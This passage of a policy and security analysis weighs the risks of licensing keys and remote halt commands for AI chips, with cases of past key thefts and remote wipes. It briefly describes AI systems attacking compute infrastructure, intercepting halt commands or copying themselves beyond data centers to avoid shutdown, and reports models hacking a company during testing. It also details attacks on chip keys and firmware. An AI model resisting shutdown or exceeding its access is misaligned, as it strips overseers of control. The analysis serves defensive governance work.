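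A thief with a disablement key has good reason to wait. Forged licenses can go unnoticed and stay profitable for years, but a mass halt is obvious at once and prompts the issuer to begin recovery. The thief would probably get only one large strike, and would save it for when an outage would do the most harm. The theft could therefore go unnoticed and do no damage for a long time, so a year without an attack would not show that the key was safe.

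Fast recovery helps against these attackers by shortening the outage, but it does not remove their motive as it does an extortionist's. If owners could restore their chips in six hours, hardly anyone would pay a ransom, but a six-hour outage might still be enough for a saboteur.

### The security case against kill switches

In a 2025 statement, NVIDIA called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, meaning one weakness that can bring down a whole system. It argued that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw is enough to do this. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

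This is a fair description of the simplest design, in which one key can halt every chip. But NVIDIA's examples include the GPUs in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, while the proposals mainly concern data center chips. A scanner's own GPU would not need to accept halt commands, but a hospital that analyzed its scans on rented data center GPUs could still lose that service.

NVIDIA also points to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993. The government could use keys held in escrow to read communications the chip encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and according to CSIS, foreign companies won customers by advertising alternatives without government access. Neither NVIDIA nor CSIS mentions a theft of the escrowed keys, so the episode is better evidence that such controls drive customers away than that thieves will exploit them.

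Customers already worry about remote shutdowns. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over claims that somebody could track or remotely disable its H20 chips, which NVIDIA denied. A foreign buyer may fear the lawful holder of a disablement key as much as a thief. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because the power to switch off other countries' chips would give its holder leverage that many governments would find unacceptable.

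Researchers who favor regulating AI through chips have similar concerns. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn that malicious people, or even AI systems pursuing their own goals, could attack computing infrastructure through a mechanism that lets regulators disable chips remotely. Such an attack could cause large financial losses and, in some cases, endanger human life. The researchers conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only for a narrow set of cases.

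Some remote control of data centers already exists. Sastry and colleagues note that many cloud companies run software that can enforce rules on their machines. An intruder who took over one company's software might stop that company's chips, but a thief with a disablement key that all chips trusted could try to stop everyone's. NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure applies most strongly to such a key.

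### Narrowing the command

The issuer could limit what a thief can do with a stolen disablement key. It could use a separate key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests for licensing keys, so that a thief with one key could halt only one batch. Chips could also refuse any halt longer than a day. The thief would then have to keep sending new commands, and an owner who blocked them could use the chips again within a day. But a smuggler could escape a legitimate halt in the same way. Required delays, or a quorum of key holders, would also make forgery harder.

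A disablement command might instead only slow chips down. Ma and Forzani criticize full shutdown because it also stops harmless work on the same chip, and argue that it makes sense only when a threat is both certain and severe. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one cache, a small store of frequently used data, to an eighth of its size made the chip up to 80% slower at processing a prompt but hardly affected its speed at writing the answer. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly had roughly the opposite effect. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or about a twentieth of a millisecond.

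This kind of control would protect other programs better than a full halt, but it would do little for a company whose main business is running AI. An 80% slowdown turns a week's work into five weeks', so the owner might still pay to end it. A smaller slowdown could be harder to notice than a halt, because the owner might blame faulty software. A thief who wanted to delay a competitor might rather slow its chips by 10% for months than stop them for a day.

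Sastry and colleagues would also exclude small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI from such controls. A forged command then could not reach home computers or most medical devices. But the largest AI data centers would remain exposed, and they are the most attractive targets for extortion and sabotage.

### When a fast stop is worth the risk

The better argument for halt commands is that waiting for licenses to expire can be too slow. The example license in Petrie's firmware design lasts 6.8 days. If expiry times are evenly spread, half the chips will still be running 3.4 days after the regulator stops issuing licenses. If every chip also has one spare license in storage, none will stop for the first 6.8 days. Petrie suggests choosing the number of licenses so that regulators can still halt chips in an emergency, but a smaller supply makes any interruption worse for honest owners.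 A halt command could stop connected chips in seconds without requiring constant renewals.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes emergencies in which this speed could matter, such as an AI system operating outside human control in a data center, or a criminal using AI for a large cyberattack. During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down the most powerful models (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*).

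*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill that relies on legal orders. It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, and a company could face fines of up to $20 million a day. If the operator cooperates, such an order may be all the government needs. According to Barnett and colleagues, shutting down AI systems that are confined to data centers is relatively straightforward technically. The staff can switch off the machines, and a thief cannot forge their decision by stealing a key.

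A halt command would be most useful if the operator refused to act, could not act in time or had lost control of its systems. It could also stop many data centers at once, without anyone first having to reach hundreds of people by phone. But an operator who refuses can block the command, and Ma and Forzani expect that a hostile AI system might try to intercept it. If the system had copied itself to personal computers, a command to data center chips would not stop those copies. Barnett and colleagues are not sure that anyone could shut down such a system.

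The case for a halt command therefore depends on how often an emergency would involve chips that the issuer can reach but the operator cannot or will not stop quickly. Nobody has good evidence on this. If such emergencies are rare, a government could rely on legal orders and power switches, and there would be no disablement key to steal. If they are likely and could be catastrophic, the government might reasonably accept the risk of theft, provided lawful owners could recover quickly from a forged command.

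## How chip design links the two thefts

If chips are designed without a halt command, there is no disablement key to steal, but attackers can still stop the chips. When chips shut down as their licenses expire, anyone who can block new licenses can stop them without signing anything. An attacker who copies the licensing key can keep unauthorized chips running, and an attacker who destroys every copy of the key can stop authorized chips by preventing renewals.

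### Copying the key, destroying it and cutting the channel

Petrie's 2025 paper distinguishes three attacks: copying the key, destroying it, and cutting the connection between the chips and the issuer. Destroying every copy of the key stops the chips permanently because nobody can issue licenses anymore, while cutting the connection stops them only until licenses can get through again.

If an attacker destroys the key, a chip with five days left on its license keeps working for those five days, provided it stays on. But in the 2025 design, the remaining time resets to zero at every restart, and the owner can't store spare licenses. If a data center lost power the day after the attack, its chips would not start again. With Petrie's firmware design, a restarted chip could still use the next stored license.

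Whether a chip can be used again after its last license runs out depends on where it stores the public key. In the firmware design, the chipmaker can release firmware with a new public key, and the issuer can start again with a new private key. Owners might lose days or weeks of work. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the silicon and no new private key will match it, so the chips are scrap. At $30,000 each, replacing a million of them would cost $30 billion.

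Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the key in different places. This makes the key much harder to destroy but somewhat easier to steal, since a saboteur has to reach every copy and a thief needs only one. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of a thief copying the key and a separate 5% chance of a saboteur destroying it. With three sites, the chance that a thief gets a copy rises from 5% to 14%, while the chance of losing all the copies falls from 5% to about 1 in 8,000. Encryption makes a stolen backup less useful, but someone then has to keep the decryption key safe, and the backups are worthless if that key is lost.

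An intruder who copied the key and then destroyed the issuer's copies would be the only person able to issue licenses, so every owner, lawful or not, would depend on the intruder. The intruder would have to reach every backup, which is difficult if different people run the sites and much easier if one administrator can log in to all of them. A stolen licensing key would then work better for extortion than a stolen disablement key, because the victim would not have to trust a promise. An owner could buy a license, see that the chip accepted it, and get a known amount of running time. The intruder could sell licenses a week at a time. With the firmware design, the extortion could continue only until the chipmaker re-keyed the chips, but with a hardwired key it could continue for as long as the chips lasted.

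Cutting the channel is easier but does less damage. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days and sending them by satellite or on physical storage devices if the network fails. In the 2025 design, with 1,000 security blocks per chip, the random numbers from 10,000 chips come to about 160 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If a courier can get to the issuer and back before the licenses expire, cutting off one data center's internet connection achieves little. An attack on the issuer's signing servers would be more serious, because it would affect every owner and couriers couldn't get new licenses either.

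### What a firmware-signing key can do

In the firmware design, the chipmaker's signature protects both the license check and the regulator's public key, so a thief with the firmware-signing key can change either. The thief can run unauthorized chips by signing firmware that skips the check or contains the thief's own public key. The thief can also stop chips by signing firmware that blocks computation, or that contains a public key whose private key nobody has, so every genuine license fails. Petrie notes that an attacker may not need to steal the key, since an employee of the chipmaker could be persuaded to add a backdoor to an official release.

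Rollback protection could make a malicious update very hard to undo. To keep owners from returning to old firmware that has no license check, the chip permanently records the lowest firmware version it may load, and this number can only go up. A thief's firmware will pass this version check if its version number is high enough. If that firmware then raised the minimum to the highest possible value, the chip would reject everything the chipmaker released afterwards. Repairing the chip would require replacing the part that stores the number, or the whole chip.

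Smugglers will willingly install firmware that unlocks their chips, but a thief who wants to stop a lawful owner's chips has to trick the owner into installing the firmware. The thief would probably have to break into the chipmaker's update service or the owner's systems. As with forged halt commands, owners who install updates promptly are most at risk.

A chip built without licensing or a kill switch still loads signed firmware, so a thief with the maker's firmware-signing key could try to disable it. Licensing adds to this risk because it gives smugglers, too, a reason to want that key.

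In Petrie's 2025 design, a stolen firmware-signing key would not unlock the chip, because the license check is in the wiring, where firmware can't remove it or change the public key. The stolen key might still let a thief disable the chip. Some component has to collect the random numbers and return the licenses, and Petrie suggests the small control processors already on NVIDIA chips. He considers their security less important because the security blocks trust nothing outside themselves. That is a good argument when the concern is unauthorized use, but firmware that threw the licenses away would let every block run down to zero. Petrie also says attackers must not be able to use the blocks to prevent legitimate work, so a chipmaker would have to protect the delivery of licenses as well as the check.

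### How replacing a stolen key can stop honest owners' chips

If a thief copies the licensing key and the issuer responds by no longer signing with it, this cuts off only the people who relied on the issuer. The thief's customers are unaffected because they get their licenses from the thief.

Suppose licenses last 6.8 days, as in Petrie's example, with expiry times evenly spread and no spare licenses. The issuer stops signing immediately, and new firmware and licenses take 10 days to reach owners. By then, honest owners' chips have been idle for an average of 6.6 days, while smuggled chips have kept running.

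It would be better for the issuer to keep signing with the old key until each owner has switched. Even then, an owner who updates the firmware before receiving a license from the new key will have a chip that won't run. Loading new firmware normally requires a restart, which wipes out the chip's remaining allowance, and the new firmware rejects stored licenses signed with the old key. If the issuer can approve 50,000 chips a day and a million need new licenses, the last owners wait 20 days. They can keep working in the meantime only if the issuer goes on renewing their old licenses. A government might find it hard to defend signing anything with a key that it knows a thief has, but stopping would harm legitimate owners rather than the thief.

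If the key is hardwired, the issuer can't switch to a new one. It can keep issuing licenses even though the same key unlocks smuggled chips, or it can stop, which shuts down only the lawful ones. Some ordinary computers have this problem. According to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023), leaked keys could sign malicious firmware that passed a security check built into computers with Intel chips. The matching public key is fused into the chipset, so a manufacturer can't replace it on machines it has already sold.

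A chipmaker could build a spare public key into each chip and give the issuer a way to tell chips to stop trusting the first one. That message would have to be signed, and a thief who could forge it might cancel both keys, leaving the chip unable to accept any license. The key that signs cancellations would therefore work as a disablement key, unless the chipmaker programmed the chip never to cancel its last key. Smugglers would not deliver the cancellation to their chips, so those chips would keep trusting the first key.

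Breaking the signature scheme has the same effect as stealing the private key, because an attacker can then calculate that key from the public one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how an AI model had reduced the work of recovering the smallest keys of HAWK, a candidate US signature standard not yet in use, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

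### Splitting the power to sign

Petrie recommends a quorum for licensing keys, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the idea to a broader system called flexHEG. Each AI chip would come in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, to a quorum of states, or to various groups in between.

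*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a processor checks an update. The processor holds a list of approved signers and their public keys. It ignores any signature from a signer who is not on the list and any second signature from the same signer. It then checks the rest and accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones. If it counted duplicates, a thief with one stolen key could sign k times.

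The same check would work for licenses. If k of n holders must sign, a forger needs k keys. To block all licenses, an attacker must make n−k+1 keys unavailable, which leaves only k−1. The attacker can do this without copying the keys, by destroying them or persuading their holders not to sign.

Suppose there are five key holders, each with a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a separate 5% chance of losing the use of it. What happens to one holder does not affect the others.

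| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge | Chance of forgery | Lost keys that block all licenses | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

With a single key that carried the same risks, forgery and blockage would each have a 5% chance, so requiring three of five signatures makes each about 43 times less likely. Each required signature beyond three makes forgery less likely but a blockage more likely. If all five must sign, forgery is almost impossible, but there is more than a one in five chance that honest owners get no licenses.

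The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran into this problem in its 2025 online election. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his, so nobody could read the result and the association had to hold the election again. It now requires two of the three parts. If each part had a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, the change would cut the chance of a blocked count from 14% to 0.7%, but raise the chance that a thief collects enough parts from about 0.01% to 0.7%. The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire to read the votes, and it gave up that protection.

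These figures depend heavily on the keys being independent. If all five holders use the same model of security device, one flaw could expose every key. If there is a 1% chance of this, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to 1.1% with three signatures required, and from 0.00003% to 1% with five. Requiring five signatures instead of three then barely reduces the chance of forgery, and the chance of a blockage is still at least 22.6%. The holders would gain more by using different equipment than by requiring more signatures.

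Requiring more signatures is less risky for halt commands than for licenses, because lawful chips stop if too few holders can sign a license but keep running if too few can sign a halt. A government could require all five holders to sign a halt, making a forged one extremely unlikely, and still require only three to sign a license. However, one missing or reluctant holder could then prevent a halt in an emergency.

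At the opposite extreme, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so nobody could disable a chip unless all those states agreed to withhold their licenses. This design, shown in the first row of the table, protects owners very well against a hostile government or a destroyed key, but a thief needs only one key and can steal it from the state with the weakest security.

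A chip can also end up with a strict quorum because of its circuit design. Petrie would put several kinds of security block on each chip, some using quantum-resistant signatures and some using no public-key cryptography at all, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the chip. But the chip computes correctly only if every block permits its part of the work. If there are three kinds of block, each with its own key, a forger needs all three keys, while a saboteur needs to destroy only one. Blocks that share a secret with the issuer add another weak point, because the issuer must store all the secrets. A million chips with 1,000 such blocks each and a 32-byte secret per block would require 32 gigabytes of storage, so somebody could copy the whole database onto a memory stick. If the issuer lost the database, the chips could never receive valid licenses again.

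Nobody has built a quorum system for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared approval for AI training runs as speculative and lists open questions, including what should happen when a signer does not respond. For licenses, the answer determines whether one official's absence can stop other people's chips from working.

### Updates that expire and states that can refuse

Under Aarne and Petrie's basic plan for an international agreement, a small group of major states or blocs would have to agree unanimously on any change to the rules that chips enforce. Each update would expire after a set time, for example three months, and a chip that had not received a new one would lock. Because the states might fail to agree, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, could extend the life of the current update.

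Expiring updates would limit the damage from a stolen licensing key, as long as the public key is in the firmware. A thief could still forge licenses, but the customers' chips would need new firmware within three months, which could contain a new public key. To keep forging working licenses, the thief would have to steal the new licensing key or obtain enough update-signing keys. In Petrie's simpler firmware design, a customer can refuse updates and use forged licenses for years.

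The drawback is that honest owners face a second deadline, when every chip locks unless the states have agreed on an update or an extension. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state could use this threat to extract concessions from the others, especially if it had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, which would lock everyone else's chips while its own kept running. If extensions, like updates, required every state's signature, an attacker could also lock every chip by destroying one state's key.

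Another quorum choice is how many states must approve an extension. If one is enough, stopping all the chips means disabling every state's key. A single state, or a thief with its key, could also secretly extend an old update and keep using it after everyone had agreed on stricter rules. If there are three states and a majority must approve, two of them can coerce the third by withholding approval. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates. This would restrain a dishonest state, but not a thief who copied the key out of the device. They leave the details to further research.

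Some people might welcome a veto for each state. Aarne and Petrie give the argument that AI development affects everyone, so perhaps it should continue only while all the major powers consent. However, each veto is also a target for sabotage. Other states can negotiate with a government that refuses to sign, but a government whose key is gone cannot sign even if it agrees.

One way to reduce the harm is to let chips fall back on a minimal set of rules when their update expires. The chips could still do small jobs, or run AI models that the states had already approved, but not train powerful new ones. An attacker who blocked all updates would then slow owners down without stopping them. But Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could withdraw the fallback rules. If the rules contained a security flaw, the states would need the owners' cooperation to fix it, and smugglers would not cooperate.

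Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change who may approve later updates. The states would need this to admit a new member or replace a compromised key. But a thief who collected enough signatures just once could authorize an update that made the thief the only approver. From then on, the thief would control whether any chip that installed it could run. The states could guard against this by requiring more signatures for changes to the list of approvers than for routine updates, which the proposal permits.

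Another proposed feature could unintentionally let a thief use a licensing key to disable chips. Each license would state the oldest firmware version the chip may run, so that owners have to install updates. A thief with the licensing key could forge a license that requires a version that doesn't exist. If the chip recorded that requirement permanently, it would lock until the chipmaker released firmware with a high enough version number. The thief would have to get the license onto somebody else's chip, which would be easier if owners loaded licenses automatically. The chip could prevent the attack by applying the requirement only while that license was in use, or by rejecting any license that requires a version far ahead of its own.

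### How long a license should last

Longer licenses protect honest owners from a lost key or a broken connection, but they also delay a regulator who wants to stop chips. The table shows both effects for a three-day outage, assuming expiry times are evenly spread, nobody has spare licenses, and no chip restarts.

| License length | Average time each chip is idle during the outage | Average time a chip runs after the regulator stops issuing licenses |
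|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5 days | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 15 hours | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 3.6 hours | 15 days |
| 90 days | 1.2 hours | 45 days |

The first few days of a license's length provide most of the protection. Lengthening it from a day to a week cuts the average chip's idle time by almost two days. Lengthening it from a week to a month cuts about 12 more hours, but makes the regulator wait more than four times as long for it to expire. If the issuer can nearly always restore service within three days, a license of a week or two looks about right. If an attacker destroys a hardwired key, a longer license only gives owners more time to prepare.

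The averages understate the harm to large training runs, because a few stopped chips can stall the rest. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with seven-day licenses, about 60 licenses expire every hour, so an outage would interrupt the run almost immediately. The operator could avoid this by renewing every license on the same day, well before any expired.

Short licenses make a blockage easier for the attacker. They make a stolen licensing key less useful only if the thief's customers have to come back for each new license, which they might have to do in the 2025 design but not in the firmware design.

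Petrie also describes a version of the security block that replaces the random number generator with the block's identification number and a counter that goes up by one for each license. Recording a license a day for five years would take about 2,000 bits of permanent memory. Since anyone can predict the next number, the issuer could sign licenses in advance and honest owners could store them for emergencies. But a thief could also sign years of licenses and disappear, which the random numbers were supposed to prevent.

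### Separate keys for separate batches

Separate licensing keys for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests, make a total loss much less likely. Suppose a million chips come in 20 equal batches, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen. The average loss is 50,000 chips, the same as with a single key. The chance of losing control of at least some chips rises from 5% to 64%, but the chance of losing control of all of them falls from 5% to almost zero. This works only if the issuer stores the keys separately, because a thief could otherwise steal all 20 in one break-in.

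Giving each batch of chips its own licensing key protects less against theft than it appears to, because smugglers can choose which chips they buy. A secret project that wants 10,000 chips can get them all from one batch of 50,000. Once the key to a batch is for sale, dealers will look for chips from that batch.

Mixing the batches before sale would make this harder. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer a random selection of chips, though their reason is to prevent anyone who sabotaged a production run from reliably buying the affected chips. If each buyer received chips from all 20 batches, a project with one stolen key would have to acquire about 200,000 chips to find 10,000 it could unlock, unless dealers sorted them first. Dealers probably would, since a chip's owner can read its identification number, but they would have to acquire many more chips.

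Separate disablement keys limit a thief more reliably than separate licensing keys do, because the thief can't get around the limit by acquiring chips that match the stolen key. If each owner's chips come from a single batch, a stolen key could halt all of one owner's chips while leaving most other owners unaffected. If the batches are mixed, the same key could interrupt every owner's work, but each would lose only about 5% of its chips. Mixing is probably better for owners, because far more of them could manage with 95% of their chips than with none. It would also make it harder for a thief to single out one company.

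### Delaying halt commands or leaving them out

Electricity companies have considered a similar problem with meters they can switch off remotely. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013) proposes that each meter wait for a random time before obeying a disconnect command. This keeps the load on the grid from changing abruptly and gives the company time to stop an attack. The researchers found that a geometric delay, in which a meter has the same small chance of acting at each step, could greatly reduce the size of an attack with little effect on the company's daily work.

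If each chip had a 2% chance per hour of acting on a halt command, 11% would have stopped after six hours and 38% after a day. Owners who disconnected their chips from the command system within six hours could save nearly 90% of them. Spreading out the shutdown would also help the grid, since a million chips drawing 700 watts each use 700 megawatts, and a sudden halt would remove all that demand at once.

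However, random delays suit meters better than AI chips. A household loses nothing while its meter stays on, but a training run on 10,000 chips would lose about 200 of them in the first hour and probably stall. A fixed delay would be better for chip owners. If every chip waited 24 hours and warned its owner in the meantime, a forged command would do no harm until the second day.

Any delay in carrying out a halt command makes a stolen disablement key less valuable, especially to an extortionist, without affecting the value of a stolen licensing key. But a 24-hour delay gives up much of the speed that is the main argument for a halt command. The problem would remain if chips carried out small halts immediately and delayed only large ones, because a chip has no way to detect how many others have received a command, and a thief could sign a million commands that each named one chip.

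The issuer would also need a way to cancel a forged command during the delay. If it used signed cancellations, a thief with the cancellation key could cancel a genuine command to halt smuggled chips, much as a thief with the licensing key could forge licenses for them. Signing cancellations with the disablement key would avoid creating another key, but a thief who had stolen the disablement key could issue a new command each time the issuer canceled one.

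If chips have no halt command, there is no disablement key to steal. To stop lawful chips, an attacker would have to destroy the licensing key, block new licenses for longer than a license lasts, or get malicious firmware onto the chips. With week-long licenses, the first two would give the issuer several days to respond. The licensing key would be no harder to steal, however. The regulator would also be under pressure to shorten licenses, because it would have no faster way to stop chips in an emergency than letting their licenses expire. If it cut them from a week to a day, an attacker who blocked the issuer for three days would idle the average chip for two and a half days instead of 15 hours.

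## Past thefts of keys that grant access and keys that cut it off

There are no known thefts of licensing or disablement keys for AI chips, but other products have had similar controls for years, and both criminals and governments have misused them. Spies have opened email accounts with a stolen Microsoft key, and insiders at South Africa's power company have created fraudulent electricity credit. Attackers have also locked phones and erased office computers using commands meant for the devices' owners to use. In 2024, a faulty software update accidentally stopped millions of computers at once, showing the harm a mass shutdown can cause.

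| Case | What the attacker controlled | Who gained | Who bore the cost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple devices, 2014 | Owners' passwords | Possibly the extortionists | Device owners | Unclear |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | A copied signing key | Spies linked to China | People whose email the spies read | About 11 days after the first report |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Nothing (an accident) | Nobody | Mostly CrowdStrike's customers | Days |
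| Eskom electricity credit, disclosed 2024 | The system that issues the credit | Insiders and their customers | Eskom | At least nine months after disclosure |
| Stryker, 2026 | Device-management software | A group linked to Iran | Stryker, its customers and some patients | 29 days |

These cases are better evidence of what happens after a theft than of how often thefts happen. A shutdown is obvious, but a thief who forges permissions tries to stay hidden, so some thefts of keys that grant access have probably never been discovered. Only the Microsoft attackers are known to have had a stolen signing key. The others took over accounts or systems that already had the authority to issue commands.

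### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, the company's identity system signs a token, a temporary digital pass. The email server opens the mailbox for anyone who presents a validly signed token, much as a chip would run for anyone with a valid license. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began signing its own tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

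In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and outside experts. The panel links the hackers to China and considers their purpose espionage. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also got into the email of Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips.

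The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, a month after the first known break-in, while Microsoft had not noticed it at all. The department had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had raised false alarms before. If the department had not bought the logs, or had dismissed the alert, the spies might have continued for much longer.

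Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including that an insider stole it at its creation and that an adversary used a quantum computer. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the theft happened. Microsoft suspects a connection with an earlier break-in, when the same group was inside its corporate network between April and August 2021, but it has no specific evidence. If the suspicion is right, the group had the key for about two years before anyone found out. A regulator whose licensing key leaked could similarly be unable to tell how many licenses a thief had already signed.

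Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed the removal. Staff replaced the keys on this older system by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. Nothing alerted them that an old key was still active. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the stolen copy would have been useless in 2023. An issuer of chip licenses would also be tempted to put off replacing its keys, because replacing them can stop honest owners' chips and the benefit is invisible unless somebody has stolen the old key.

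The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had put its consumer and business keys on one shared list, and some of the software that checked tokens did not distinguish between them, so the stolen key could open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. If batches of AI chips had separate licensing keys, each chip would likewise need to check that a license was signed with the key for its own batch. If every chip stored the public keys for all the batches and accepted a signature that matched any of them, a thief with one private key could unlock every batch.

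Once Microsoft understood the problem, it fixed it quickly. Between June 24 and June 27, it invalidated the key and cleared the stored credentials that came from it, finishing about 11 days after the State Department first contacted the company. The group almost immediately returned to phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), which suggests that the forged tokens had stopped working.

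AI chips would be much harder to fix after a key theft. Microsoft could make the stolen key worthless on its own because it runs the servers that check the tokens, whereas re-keying a smuggled chip requires its owner's cooperation. Re-keying could not undo the harm to Microsoft's customers, because the spies already had the emails. Unauthorized computing, however, continues over time, so a regulator that could make chips reject the stolen key would at least prevent future use.

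Storm-0558 may also have stolen keys like this before. The board notes that industry researchers link the group to a 2011 break-in at the security company RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The intruders stole the secret keys used to generate those codes. Anyone who runs a licensing system for AI chips should therefore expect attacks from well-funded groups that have been looking for keys for years.

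### Phones held for ransom

Apple's Find My iPhone service lets people lock a lost device remotely. On May 26, 2014, a woman in Melbourne was using her iPad when it locked itself, and her phone showed a ransom demand from "Oleg Pliss", according to Elmer-DeWitt (2014) in *The Oleg Pliss affair*. Hers was the first of many reports, which filled 23 pages of Apple's support forum within days, according to Hunt in *The mechanics of the iCloud "hack"*. Most victims were Australian, but the attacks spread to New Zealand, the United States and Canada.

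Apple said nobody had compromised iCloud, and it told victims to change their passwords, according to AppleInsider's *Apple says iCloud not compromised in Australian ransom scheme*. By June 10, Russian authorities had arrested two hackers. The hackers had reportedly collected passwords through fake Apple login pages, according to Yank (2014), in *Apple Devices in Australia and New Zealand Receive Ransom Demands*, a security company's blog post.

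The extortionists who targeted Apple users needed each victim's password, which gave them control of only that person's devices. They asked for no more than about $100, and it is unclear how many people paid. Victims learned of the attack immediately, since an extortionist has to tell the victim. Somebody with a disablement key could threaten many chip owners without having to trick each one, though the commands would still have to reach the chips.

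### Computers erased at Stryker

The attack on Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment, was much more damaging. On March 11, 2026, intruders erased many of its employees' computers and phones. An anonymous source with knowledge of the attack told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the intruders had used Microsoft Intune. Companies use Intune to manage employees' devices and to remotely wipe any that are lost or stolen. An employee told an Irish newspaper that colleagues with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had lost the data on those too.

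Estimates of how many devices were wiped vary widely. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported thousands, while *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) put the number in the tens of thousands. The attackers claimed more than 200,000 computers, servers and phones, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

A group called Handala took credit for the attack, which came less than two weeks after the war between the United States and Iran began. The US Justice Department says that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the group's websites, and that the group called the attack retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran's side. Stryker said the attack did not use ransomware, so the attackers apparently wanted to do damage.

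The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Some patients who needed personalized implants had their procedures rescheduled because of shipping delays, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). The company said in an April 9 filing, 29 days after the attack, that it was fully operational again (Whooley, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*, 2026).

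Stryker has not given a total for its losses. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that first-quarter sales were $6 billion, up 2.6% from a year earlier. Stryker still expected growth of 8% to 9.5% for the full year. If first-quarter sales had grown at that rate, they would have been about $300–400 million higher. This is only a rough guide to the cost, because other things also affect sales and many orders were probably delayed rather than lost. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, expected the distortions to even out over the year.

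The damage was limited to what the management software could reach. Stryker's surgical robots, defibrillators and hospital beds kept working because they did not depend on the company's internal Microsoft systems. A disablement key that worked on every AI chip would not be confined to one company. But recovery could be easier in one way, because halting a chip does not erase the data on its server. If the owner could get a valid resume order, there would be much less to rebuild than after a wipe.

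The wipe was immediately obvious, unlike the break-in that made it possible. Stryker at first found no malicious software, but investigators later discovered a file that the intruders had used to run commands and hide their activity.

After the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices. Intune would enforce this rule, so it would stop an intruder who had taken over one administrator's account. For AI chips, the chip itself would have to require two signatures. If only the issuer's software required the second approval, a thief with a copy of the disablement key could avoid the check by not using that software.

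### Farm machines locked after looting

Remote locks can also work as intended. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 machines, worth almost $5 million in total, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but could not start the combine harvesters there because somebody had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* bases this account on a single contact in the city, unnamed for safety reasons. The German broadcaster DW found some support for it in a Facebook post in which Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also among those looted, wrote that they had been locked remotely.

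The case is evidence that a halt command can reach stolen equipment in hostile territory. The looters had evidently left the machines connected, and the machines also transmitted their location along the way. Chip smugglers are less likely to make this mistake. Soldiers who loot a dealership may know little about its machines, but a buyer who pays millions of dollars for smuggled servers will learn how to isolate them before switching them on.

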